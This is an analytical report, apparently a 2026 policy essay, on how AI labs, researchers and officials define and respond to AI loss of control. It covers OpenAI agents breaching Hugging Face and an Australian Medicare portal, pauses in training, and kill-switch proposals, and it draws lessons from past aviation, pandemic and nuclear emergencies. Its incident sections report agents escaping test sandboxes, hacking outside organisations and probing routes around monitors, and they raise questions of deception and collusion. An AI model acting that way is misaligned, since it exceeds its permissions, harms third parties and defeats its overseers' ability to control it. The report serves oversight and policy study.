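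The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Fortune's July article reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues thought that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This difference in belief could affect what OpenAI does next. If the agents wanted answers, keeping answers out of reach would remove the motive. But if they wanted to know how people would judge them, they may have a reason to go exploring in almost any test.

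Stix and colleagues advise officials to concentrate on a system's surroundings, meaning where it is used, what it can access and what it has permission to do, because researchers don't yet understand which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They add that an ordinary malfunction could do the same damage as misalignment. For the July incident, this approach means asking why a test of hacking skill offered any path to the internet. An engineer who saw only a bug and a safety researcher who saw a scheming model could both work on that question without first agreeing on the motive.

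Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI asked the METR and Redwood team to examine only July 7 to 13, so the behavior that emerged in May fell outside the team's remit. According to The Decoder, METR afterwards called for independent investigations into whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, whether instances of a model colluded, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would also look for the training runs that reinforced the behavior. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first, to establish basic facts.

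Hawley treated the breach as caused by a dangerous product in his inquiry into OpenAI, his September 30 hearing and his liability bill. His "rogue AI" label suggests an agent that turned on its owner, whereas Carreira described one that pursued its test too far. A court could hold the maker responsible in either case, so Hawley's remedy doesn't depend on which account is right.

California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would have to answer a narrower question, whether the law required OpenAI to report the breach. There is no sign that anyone was hurt, so the breach doesn't fit the category for loss of control. It might fit another category, which requires a developer to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.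 The July test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely did things it wasn't watching. METR wants investigators to answer this question, among others, over weeks or months, but the law requires a report within 15 days of discovery. The EU code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach is easier to apply on the first day, because it doesn't depend on the model's methods.

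The definitions of lost control also lead to different verdicts on the breach. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill easily covers it, since the agents broke their operators' rules. Under the 2025 International AI Safety Report, it is not a loss of control, because there was a way to regain control. Stix and colleagues would presumably call it a deviation, unless the damage turned out to be enormous. The EU code and the February IST paper are harder to apply, because both depend on what people were able to do, and for about a week OpenAI didn't try to stop the agents because it didn't know about the problem. A company that can switch off an agent as soon as it learns of a problem has kept control in one sense, but the agent can harm others before then. Definitions that mention oversight fit this case better, since oversight had clearly failed.

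IST's warning levels have a different problem because they assume that the effects of a test stay inside it. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, which is where this behavior arose. Level 4 lists widespread incidents in use, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. The breach has some of these features. The agents acquired resources without permission, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count coordination with other AI systems to get around human control as a form of manipulation. The breach also harmed a real company. But the paper separates the level 4 criteria with semicolons, and it is unclear whether meeting one is enough, so two careful analysts could rate the same event 1 and 4.

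### Warnings that OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report on how the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. This gives some support to both sides of the IST split. Those who expect reliable warnings can point out that the signs came weeks before the breach, while skeptics can reply that a warning isn't reliable if the people best placed to see it miss it or don't act on it.

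That could easily happen without anyone being reckless. An engineer who finds that a model has reached somewhere it shouldn't may record a flaw in the test environment, repair it and carry on. A safety researcher who saw the same record might take it as evidence about the model and ask to stop all similar tests. It isn't established whether OpenAI's staff had this misunderstanding. A plain trigger, such as stopping a whole series of tests whenever an agent reaches a system outside the test, would avoid it because staff could follow the rule without agreeing on why the agent did it. The rule would also cause many interruptions for harmless reasons, which is a real burden for a company running thousands of agents and the main reason to expect pressure to relax it.

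Officials could not have acted on these signs, because the signs were in OpenAI's records. The IST respondents who wanted a process for responding to warnings also need a way for warnings inside a company to reach the government.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. Australia's prime minister made the case public that month, and a hearing followed in Sydney on October 6. In his December speech, Senator Bernie Sanders described it as an agent hacking into the country's healthcare system, and as the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. His reference to the healthcare system overstated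 the breach, because the agent accessed an online insurance portal, not hospital equipment.

The government was told of the agent's access between 72 and 101 days after it happened, depending on the day in June. The delay has two parts with different explanations. In the first, from June until some day in August, OpenAI didn't know about the access. This part lasted between 32 and 91 days, which is between just under half and nine-tenths of the delay. Disagreement over what is reportable can't explain it, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to report. The fault was in detection, as it was at Hugging Face.

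The remaining 10 to 40 days came after discovery, and OpenAI may have needed some of them to confirm what had happened. Attribution can be hard, as a later case showed. In September the research lab Transluce described AI agents' attempts to hack a Canadian government website but would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled earlier activity that it had confidently attributed to the company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But OpenAI had its own records, which should have made confirmation easier.

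A different idea of what is reportable could explain some of the rest, but probably not much. By August OpenAI had announced one unauthorized entry by its agents as a security incident, so it can hardly have thought such entries too minor to mention. Chalmers's method also supports this. Without the word "reportable", the disputed claim is that the Australian government would want to know that an AI agent had been inside a Medicare portal. It is hard to imagine anyone at OpenAI rejecting that claim.

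The word "reportable" may still have had a legal meaning. If it means that the law requires a report, OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have answered that the rules for frontier AI didn't require one to Australia, since California's reports go to a California office and the EU code's go to European authorities. An official in Canberra would use the word for anything a responsible company ought to pass on. Because the two meanings differ, a company is free to follow its own interest.

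OpenAI had reasons to delay telling the government. It published its report on the Hugging Face breach on August 26, began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a week before it told the government, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. News that its agents had also entered a government's system would have been unwelcome at any of those moments. The dates fit a decision to wait and a slow, honest inquiry equally well. The exact day in August when OpenAI confirmed the access would help to tell them apart, as would the internal messages that followed. If OpenAI had confirmed it by the start of August, a 40-day delay would be hard to explain by caution alone, especially as the company had gone public within a day of linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach. However, Hugging Face had already disclosed that breach, so silence would have achieved little.

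Other companies' disclosures also depended on someone checking. Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organizations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google reported on September 18 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Meta attributed a break-in by its Muse model to a "misconfiguration" during testing by an outside firm. Describing the event as an engineering error may well be accurate, but it also draws attention to the test and away from the model's own actions once the break-in was possible.

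As far as the companies have said, all of these cases except the Canadian attempts began in a company's own testing. Laws that apply when a model is released to the public would not have covered most of them.

### The outages of November

In a speech on December 2, Sanders called AI a national emergency. Common Dreams (2026) reports that he pointed to break-ins by rogue agents and recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and said they could mark "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure. He also cited an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the British prime minister's statement that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

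The break-ins are well documented. Nobody has shown that AI caused the outages, and the organizations affected have given other explanations.

| Date | What failed | Explanation so far | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12–13 | Microsoft email and office services worldwide | A software defect, introduced in July and unnoticed until traffic exposed it | Microsoft |
| November 13 | US air traffic communications, which stopped departures nationwide for over four hours | Old equipment overloaded after work that included a new router | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
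| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase transactions | A software bug | The bank |
| November 17 | The NSA's classified internal network | Systems that failed to restart after a software patch | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence |

Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with cyber activity or AI agents, and FAA administrator Bryan Bedford reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to International Business Times UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also stopped working. The findings are preliminary, and investigators had not established exactly why the router installation overloaded the FAA's network. The router maker's parent company said its equipment was working as configured. International Business Times UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) found no publicly established connection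 between the failures.

Officials disagreed about what to make of the outages. Hawley said that if they were a coincidence, it was the "greatest coincidence in the history of the world", while President Trump told reporters "It's fine", according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is 'fine'*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was 98% certain that cyberattacks were not the cause. He also passed on an unnamed technology expert's theory that "super intelligence" was overwhelming older systems by writing and repairing its own code. Mullin thought that this "kind of makes sense" but offered no technical evidence, Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports. He used the term for any AI that writes code, which falls far short of every definition of superintelligence that researchers use.

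AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA network outage. Clayton said that the NSA had been patching serious flaws found the month before in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*. In their November letter to the White House, Senators Cantwell and Rounds mentioned flaws that AI had discovered in a common programming language. If they meant the same flaws, AI found the weakness, people rushed to repair it, and the repair took the network down. Faster discovery may often lead to such disruption for defenders. The outage isn't a loss of control under any of the definitions, since every system involved did what people had told it to do.

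If people directed Britain's AI-assisted attacks, those were misuse and don't count as losing control either. Sanders's list mixed agents that escaped, tools that criminals used and equipment that broke. All three are reasons for concern, but a ban on superintelligence would do little about the last two. Two days before the speech, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training its next model. The delay was not a response to any of these events, according to Amodei's account in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

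Linking outages to rogue AI too early could lead people to dismiss a later, real warning, as Stix and colleagues feared. Denying a link too early is also risky, and the official denials rely mainly on accounts from the organizations whose systems failed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created to investigate serious incidents and explain them publicly, has had no members since the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that the FAA was investigating its failure together with the contractor that installed the router, and that Microsoft wrote its own account. These explanations are specific and probably right, but if an AI agent had caused one of the four outages, the first people able to notice would have been those whose systems it had fooled.

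## What a pause, a slowdown and a shutdown mean to each group

Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one future model by at least six weeks and kept selling its existing models. Common Dreams misreported this in early December 2026, saying that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models" over fears that people could lose control of them. The mistake is easy to make because AI companies stopped many different things in 2026 and used the word "pause" for most of them.

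### What a company can stop

A company can stop any of six activities without stopping the others.

- **Pre-training** is the opening stage, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it.
- **Reinforcement learning** comes later. The model attempts tasks, often as an agent with tools, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.
- **Internal use** means that staff run the model for their own work, including research on the next model.
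- **Evaluation with tools** lets testers see what the model does when it can run code or reach other computers.
- **Release** gives customers or the public access.
- **Running systems** are the copies already at work for customers, governments or the company itself.

These activities overlap, since a company may have one model on sale, another in testing and a third in training. If it holds back a release, outsiders can't misuse the model, but its own researchers can still use it to build a successor. If it postpones pre-training, it delays a future model but doesn't affect the agents it is already training. The breach of Hugging Face began in an evaluation with tools, so stopping such tests would prevent breaches that start that way, but the company would learn less about how its models behave. Stopping any one activity also frees computing power for the others.

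A company can even stop internal use of a model on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited use by staff, in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to write new tests.

### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code. In August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". A Fortune report by Forlini (2026) had a headline about a two-week pause in "AI training". Readers of the headline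 could think that all training had stopped, when OpenAI had paused one kind and so slowed training overall.

OpenAI's halt in September was broader. After an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of those models. If it applies to the whole list, pre-training could have continued, since a model learning to predict text uses no tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as having resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on October 1, which favors the second reading. The word "internal"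 also suggests that customers could use the models throughout.

OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the 22 days before that, a minister who relied on the company's public statements would have thought training was still stopped.

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving a release does not prevent a company from training a model further or using it internally.

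Anthropic disclosed its own pause on August 31. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

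| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until OpenAI judged its controls ready |
| Announced August 31 | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
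| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use with tools, for the most capable models | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| From November | Anthropic | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks |

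None of these pauses involved switching off a model that customers were using, but members of Congress who call for a kill switch usually mean one that would shut down a running system.

### What Anthropic postponed

Amodei announced the latest delay on November 30 in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which he says Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the decision. Common Dreams was therefore wrong about what stopped, and it did not mention that the delay was short. It was closer on the motive, since poor alignment is one way to lose control of a model, but protecting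 the weights from thieves has little to do with losing control.

News reports that followed the essay more closely gave the same account. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that current models stay available. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a delay in training but calls it a pause in release. Anthropic has also paused releases, which Scripps News treats as a separate step. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. This pause has limits, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

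Anthropic will start pre-training in January if it is satisfied with its progress by then, and later if not. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work in recent months and is now moving more than 100 others. It has not published a test for when the model's alignment is good enough. In Fortune, Nolan defines alignment as both following a user's instructions and adhering to human values, and a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

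Some critics doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. The best evidence against this suspicion also comes from Tech Trenches. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, filed before it sold shares to the public, had already disclosed that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month". Companies can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, so the blogger accepts that there was some delay. The disclosure also means that the decision was at least a month old when newspapers reported it as a response to the autumn's alarm.

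People also disagree about how large a six-week delay is. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, calculates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because six weeks is about half of a three-month commercial lead. But Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than the one planned for November.

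Lifland thinks more highly of another step in the essay. Anthropic will keep any new model that moves the frontier forward out of research on more capable successors for 14 days. That interrupts recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. Lifland's model predicts that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout a period of rapid progress, AI research would become fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. These figures are medians from very wide ranges and assume that AI itself will soon drive most progress. The rule also exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and the company decides which work qualifies.

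OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's essay. In it, the company recalls the September pause, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A day before the essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reports. Investors were untroubled, and Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Neither Google nor the White House appears to have answered the essay directly in the following days. Senator Sanders, who spoke two days later, wanted far more than a six-week delay.

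### Pacing, pausing and banning

The July staff letter and Amodei's essay both use the phrase "pace the frontier" but make different proposals. The employees want governments to develop the tools for a slowdown, and do not ask anyone to stop now. Amodei wants a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the pacing of frontier development. For an initial 60 to 90 days, the speed limit would bar companies from using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Under his proposal, the government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

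| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Governments, with tools still to be developed |
| Amodei's essay | Use of a much more capable model to improve later ones, and any model that poses an unacceptable risk | 60 to 90 days at first for the waiting period | A government agency |
| OpenAI's statement | Progress past agreed levels of capability | Until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient | AI companies, by shared standards |
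| Lifland | AI research and development | Until an international agreement, or until talks fail | Governments |
| Sanders's bill | Superintelligence, and work on other advanced systems | Permanently for the former, until new safety rules exist for the latter | Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model that the government orders shut down | Depends on the order | Department of Homeland Security |

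In the same essay, Amodei rejects "stopping or pausing AI development" as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports this rejection alongside his call to slow down. The two are consistent if a pause means that a company or country stops altogether, and pacing means that it continues with built-in delays. A reader who calls any delay a "pause" will think Amodei contradicts himself, since he has just announced a delay.

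In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds another ambiguity. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is an objection to the United States pausing alone, but a much weaker objection to a pause that includes China. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post outlined the case against stopping alone. If things go right 80% of the time when a careful company goes quickly, but only 60% of the time when its rivals do, the careful company makes disaster more likely by dropping out. The argument depends on the gap between those percentages, which the commenter made up for illustration. It also compares going ahead only with stopping alone, not with a joint pause.

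Lifland accepts that the American lead over China is short, but he wants to stop AI research soon, as a signal to China, and negotiate. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower work, far longer than any lead could provide. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. They disagree about how hard the safety problem is, and agreeing on a definition of "pause" would not settle that.

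OpenAI proposes limiting "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the company doesn't say where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company's models could therefore become much more capable without reaching the agreed limit.

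Sanders's bill would ban the development of AI systems that surpass human capabilities, and he plans to reintroduce it in January. The ban would be hard to apply to pre-training, the stage that Anthropic postponed, because nobody knows for certain at the start how capable the model will be. The bill's pause on other advanced systems could cover models that the ban missed. The pause would end only when lawmakers or regulators wrote the new rules, whereas every company pause of 2026 depended on the company's own judgment.

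### Who could stop a dangerous system

The phrase "kill switch" suggests that stopping an AI system takes one decision and one action. In September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, backed kill switches for AI systems that behave dangerously, along with a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation. President Trump has also said he favors kill switches, while warning that burdensome rules could make the United States lose the technology race, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

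Suppose an agent running a company's newest model breaks into an electricity supplier's network. The homeland security secretary phones the company's chief executive and asks him to pause the model. Within an hour he replies that he has. He means that his staff have halted the training run, but the secretary thinks the model is off. Copies inside the company are still writing code, customers' agents are still working, and the intruder may be one of them.

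The secretary could not have ordered the company to do more. The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, and the state laws on catastrophic risk mainly make companies publish their plans and report incidents. The government can apply pressure without a statute, but that takes time, and a company that doubts the danger can argue. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that the White House pushed in June for limits on the two companies' latest models, and that critics quickly attacked the abrupt change of policy.

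A legal power to stop a model could also be too slow. Amodei wants a clear administrative process so that officials cannot block models by "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which is a sensible protection against a government that wants to punish a company. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable because the science of measuring risk is so weak. In an emergency, officials may not have time for a hearing. OpenAI adopted a faster rule for itself in August, as Forlini reports. If the responsible teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once. A law could similarly let officials issue a short emergency order first and hear arguments afterwards.

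A rule of this kind still depends on someone detecting the problem. For about a week in July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. During the September pause, OpenAI set agents to attack its own defenses, and they escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses the agents found and said that it knew of no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that would take more skill.

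Even a company that wants to shut a model down can shut down only the copies it controls. Given Judge Lin's finding about the military's copies of Claude, a Homeland Security order to Anthropic would not stop those copies. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. An agent may also leave stolen passwords or working software on a victim's machines, and these would remain after the developer shut the agent down.

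The secretary would also need evidence that the stop had worked, and the kind of evidence depends on what was supposed to stop. For a training run, inspectors could compare the company's logs with the electricity and chips in use. To show that a running system is off, they would need a list of every copy and every place where it had access, and confirmation from the victim. For a pause of several weeks, they would need someone inside who could notice a restart. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do that, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies that promised such access have so far given less than an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations said they had not verified the repairs.

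## What other emergencies and AI crisis exercises show about mismatched terms

Lab staff, safety researchers and officials have little experience of handling an AI emergency together, so the evidence on how far mismatched terms might slow them comes mostly from other kinds of emergency and from exercises. Confusion or evasion over a single word played a part in an air crash, a pandemic and a nuclear accident. These cases are well known because something went wrong. Flight crews who misunderstand a controller but land safely, for example, seldom face an inquiry, so the known cases can't show how often words cause trouble.

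### "Priority" on Avianca Flight 52

On January 25, 1990, an Avianca Boeing 707 flying from Colombia to New York ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Bad weather had slowed air traffic along the East Coast, and controllers had made the plane circle in three places for a total of 77 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the radio calls second by second in its accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

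At 8:44 p.m. the first officer, who made all the calls to US controllers, radioed, "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long the plane could keep circling. At 8:46 the first officer said about five minutes, and within a minute the controller had cleared the flight to Kennedy airport. The controller took the plane out of the queue because of that specific time limit, after responding to the word "priority" only with a question.

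The first officer also said they no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, their alternate airport. A second controller, who was arranging the handover by telephone, missed part of this message and didn't pass it on. The controllers who took over knew the plane couldn't circle for more than five minutes, but not how little fuel it had left.

Kennedy was 39 nautical miles away, or 13 minutes at the speed the controllers had assigned. The crew tried to land about 36 minutes after the clearance. Some of the extra 23 minutes was unavoidable, because the plane had to approach the runway from the far side of the airport and other flights were in line. The confusion therefore delayed the attempt by less than 23 minutes, but the plane had only about ten minutes of fuel left after the failed landing.

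While they waited, the flight engineer said the controllers knew the plane was in trouble, and the first officer replied, "They are giving us priority". The crew apparently thought that by saying "priority" they had told the controllers about the danger, but the controllers were handling the plane much like any other arrival.

The crew abandoned the landing in wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The captain then told the first officer to say that they were in an emergency. The first officer radioed that they would try again and were "running out of fuel". When the captain checked, the first officer said he had already told the controllers about the emergency. He may have believed this, and the captain may not have been able to tell that it was wrong, because the first officer was translating the controllers' instructions into Spanish for him. Two minutes later a controller proposed taking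 the plane about 15 miles away before another approach and asked whether that was fine with their fuel. "I guess so," the first officer replied. After two engines had stopped, he was still asking for "priority".

The NTSB blamed the crash of Avianca 52 mainly on the crew, who managed their fuel badly and never declared an emergency. It also cited their failure to use the airline's dispatchers, the Federal Aviation Administration's poor management of traffic, and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. Wind shear, fatigue and stress contributed to the failed landing. Board member Christopher Hart rejected the finding about standard terms. US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes* quotes his dissent, in which he wrote that "Mayday" and "Emergency" already existed and that the pilots had failed to use them.

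Hart was right about the last ten minutes. Earlier in the flight, the crew needed a way to say they were short of fuel but not yet in distress, and "Mayday" might have seemed excessive. International rules have covered both stages since 2012. A pilot declares "minimum fuel" when any further delay could cut into the reserve, and "Mayday fuel" when the plane is on course to land with less than the reserve. Each phrase depends on a calculation, so a crew doesn't have to judge how alarmed to sound.

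The difference between the crew and the controllers was mainly one of meaning, and it led them to different beliefs about how long the plane could keep flying. Neither side wanted the landing delayed.

### "Airborne" in the Covid-19 pandemic

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization posted on social media that Covid-19 was "NOT airborne". Infection-control specialists used "airborne" for diseases such as measles and tuberculosis, which can travel long distances on particles smaller than about five micrometers. Hospitals use special isolation rooms and close-fitting respirators for these diseases. Aerosol scientists used the word for any infection that people catch by inhaling floating particles, even from someone a meter away, and they knew that much larger particles can also float. Two experts could therefore agree that singers had caught the virus from the air in a rehearsal room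 and still disagree about whether it was airborne.

They also disagreed about the facts. Many infection-control specialists thought the virus spread mostly in large droplets that fall to the ground within a meter or two. In July 2020 the aerosol scientist Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who studies how respiratory infections spread, published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognize airborne spread and recommend better ventilation. The WHO conceded that month that it couldn't rule out such spread in some indoor settings. In spring 2021 it revised its public guidance to describe infection by inhalation, but it didn't plainly use the word "airborne" until December 2021, 21 months after its post.

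It is harder to say how long the dispute delayed protection. Emphatic advice on ventilation and better masks came late, but by mid-2020 the WHO was already warning people about crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, and governments could act on their own. Under existing hospital practice, calling the disease airborne also implied that staff needed respirators, which were scarce in 2020. That gave health authorities a reason to demand strong proof, although it isn't established that the shortage decided the WHO's wording. Soumya Swaminathan, the organization's chief scientist at the time, later said she regretted that it had not called the virus airborne much earlier.

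In April 2024, after a long consultation that included both professions, the WHO published new terms. Under these terms, people emit "infectious respiratory particles" of any size, and a disease spreads "through the air" whether someone inhales the particles or they land on the eyes, nose or mouth. The consultation report said that airborne spread at short range doesn't automatically require full airborne precautions. Separating the description of how a disease spreads from the expensive precautions removed one reason to argue over the word "airborne", but the new terms came four years after the dispute began.

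### "Meltdown" at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three days later its operator, TEPCO, told the authorities that a computer simulation showed damage to between 25% and 55% of the fuel. The company's manual defined damage above 5% as a meltdown, according to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of ‘meltdown’*, but TEPCO didn't publicly use the word until May. The South China Morning Post reports that it spoke of "core damage" for those two months. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff could have identified a meltdown within three days by following the manual.

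TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, told his deputy, Sakae Muto, not to say "meltdown". Until then, Muto had been talking about the "possibility of meltdown". IEN, a trade publication, describes a video of the March 14 news conference in which an official hurries over to Muto, shows him a memo and whispers that the prime minister's office says "never to use this word". Three lawyers hired by TEPCO interviewed 70 of its current and former officials and concluded in 2016 that Muto had meant to use the word until he saw the memo.

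The lawyers found that the delay broke no law, but they didn't establish who, if anyone, had instructed Shimizu. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman in 2011, called it "unthinkable" that officials had made such a request to TEPCO, according to *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown*. A later investigation for Niigata Prefecture, where TEPCO wanted to restart another nuclear plant, concluded that Shimizu had made the decision himself. TEPCO (2016) apologized for its former leaders' instruction.

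Here the disagreement was about interests. Everyone involved could have looked up what "meltdown" meant, and TEPCO's own estimate was at least five times the threshold. Avoiding the word mostly delayed what the public learned. It probably did little to slow the emergency response, because the authorities had the percentages on March 14 and the government had already ordered people within 20 kilometers to leave. But it may have misled people outside the zone who were deciding whether to go. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) of the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations covered much larger subjects, including emergency preparedness, the regulators and TEPCO's competence.

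### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Several organizations have rehearsed AI emergencies, but few have put lab staff, safety researchers and officials in the same room. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks, held a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident with OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and officials from several governments. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies, and the companies work out whom to contact in government. The studies of teams suggest that knowing whom to ask matters. SecurityWeek reports that CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook for collaboration and test it in another exercise.

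*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a frontier AI company. IST's main conclusion from them was that monitoring and response lag well behind what models can do, which is a lesson about tools and procedures more than words. In a similar exercise described in IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants at a Washington symposium for people from government, industry and universities had to interpret ambiguous intelligence under time pressure.

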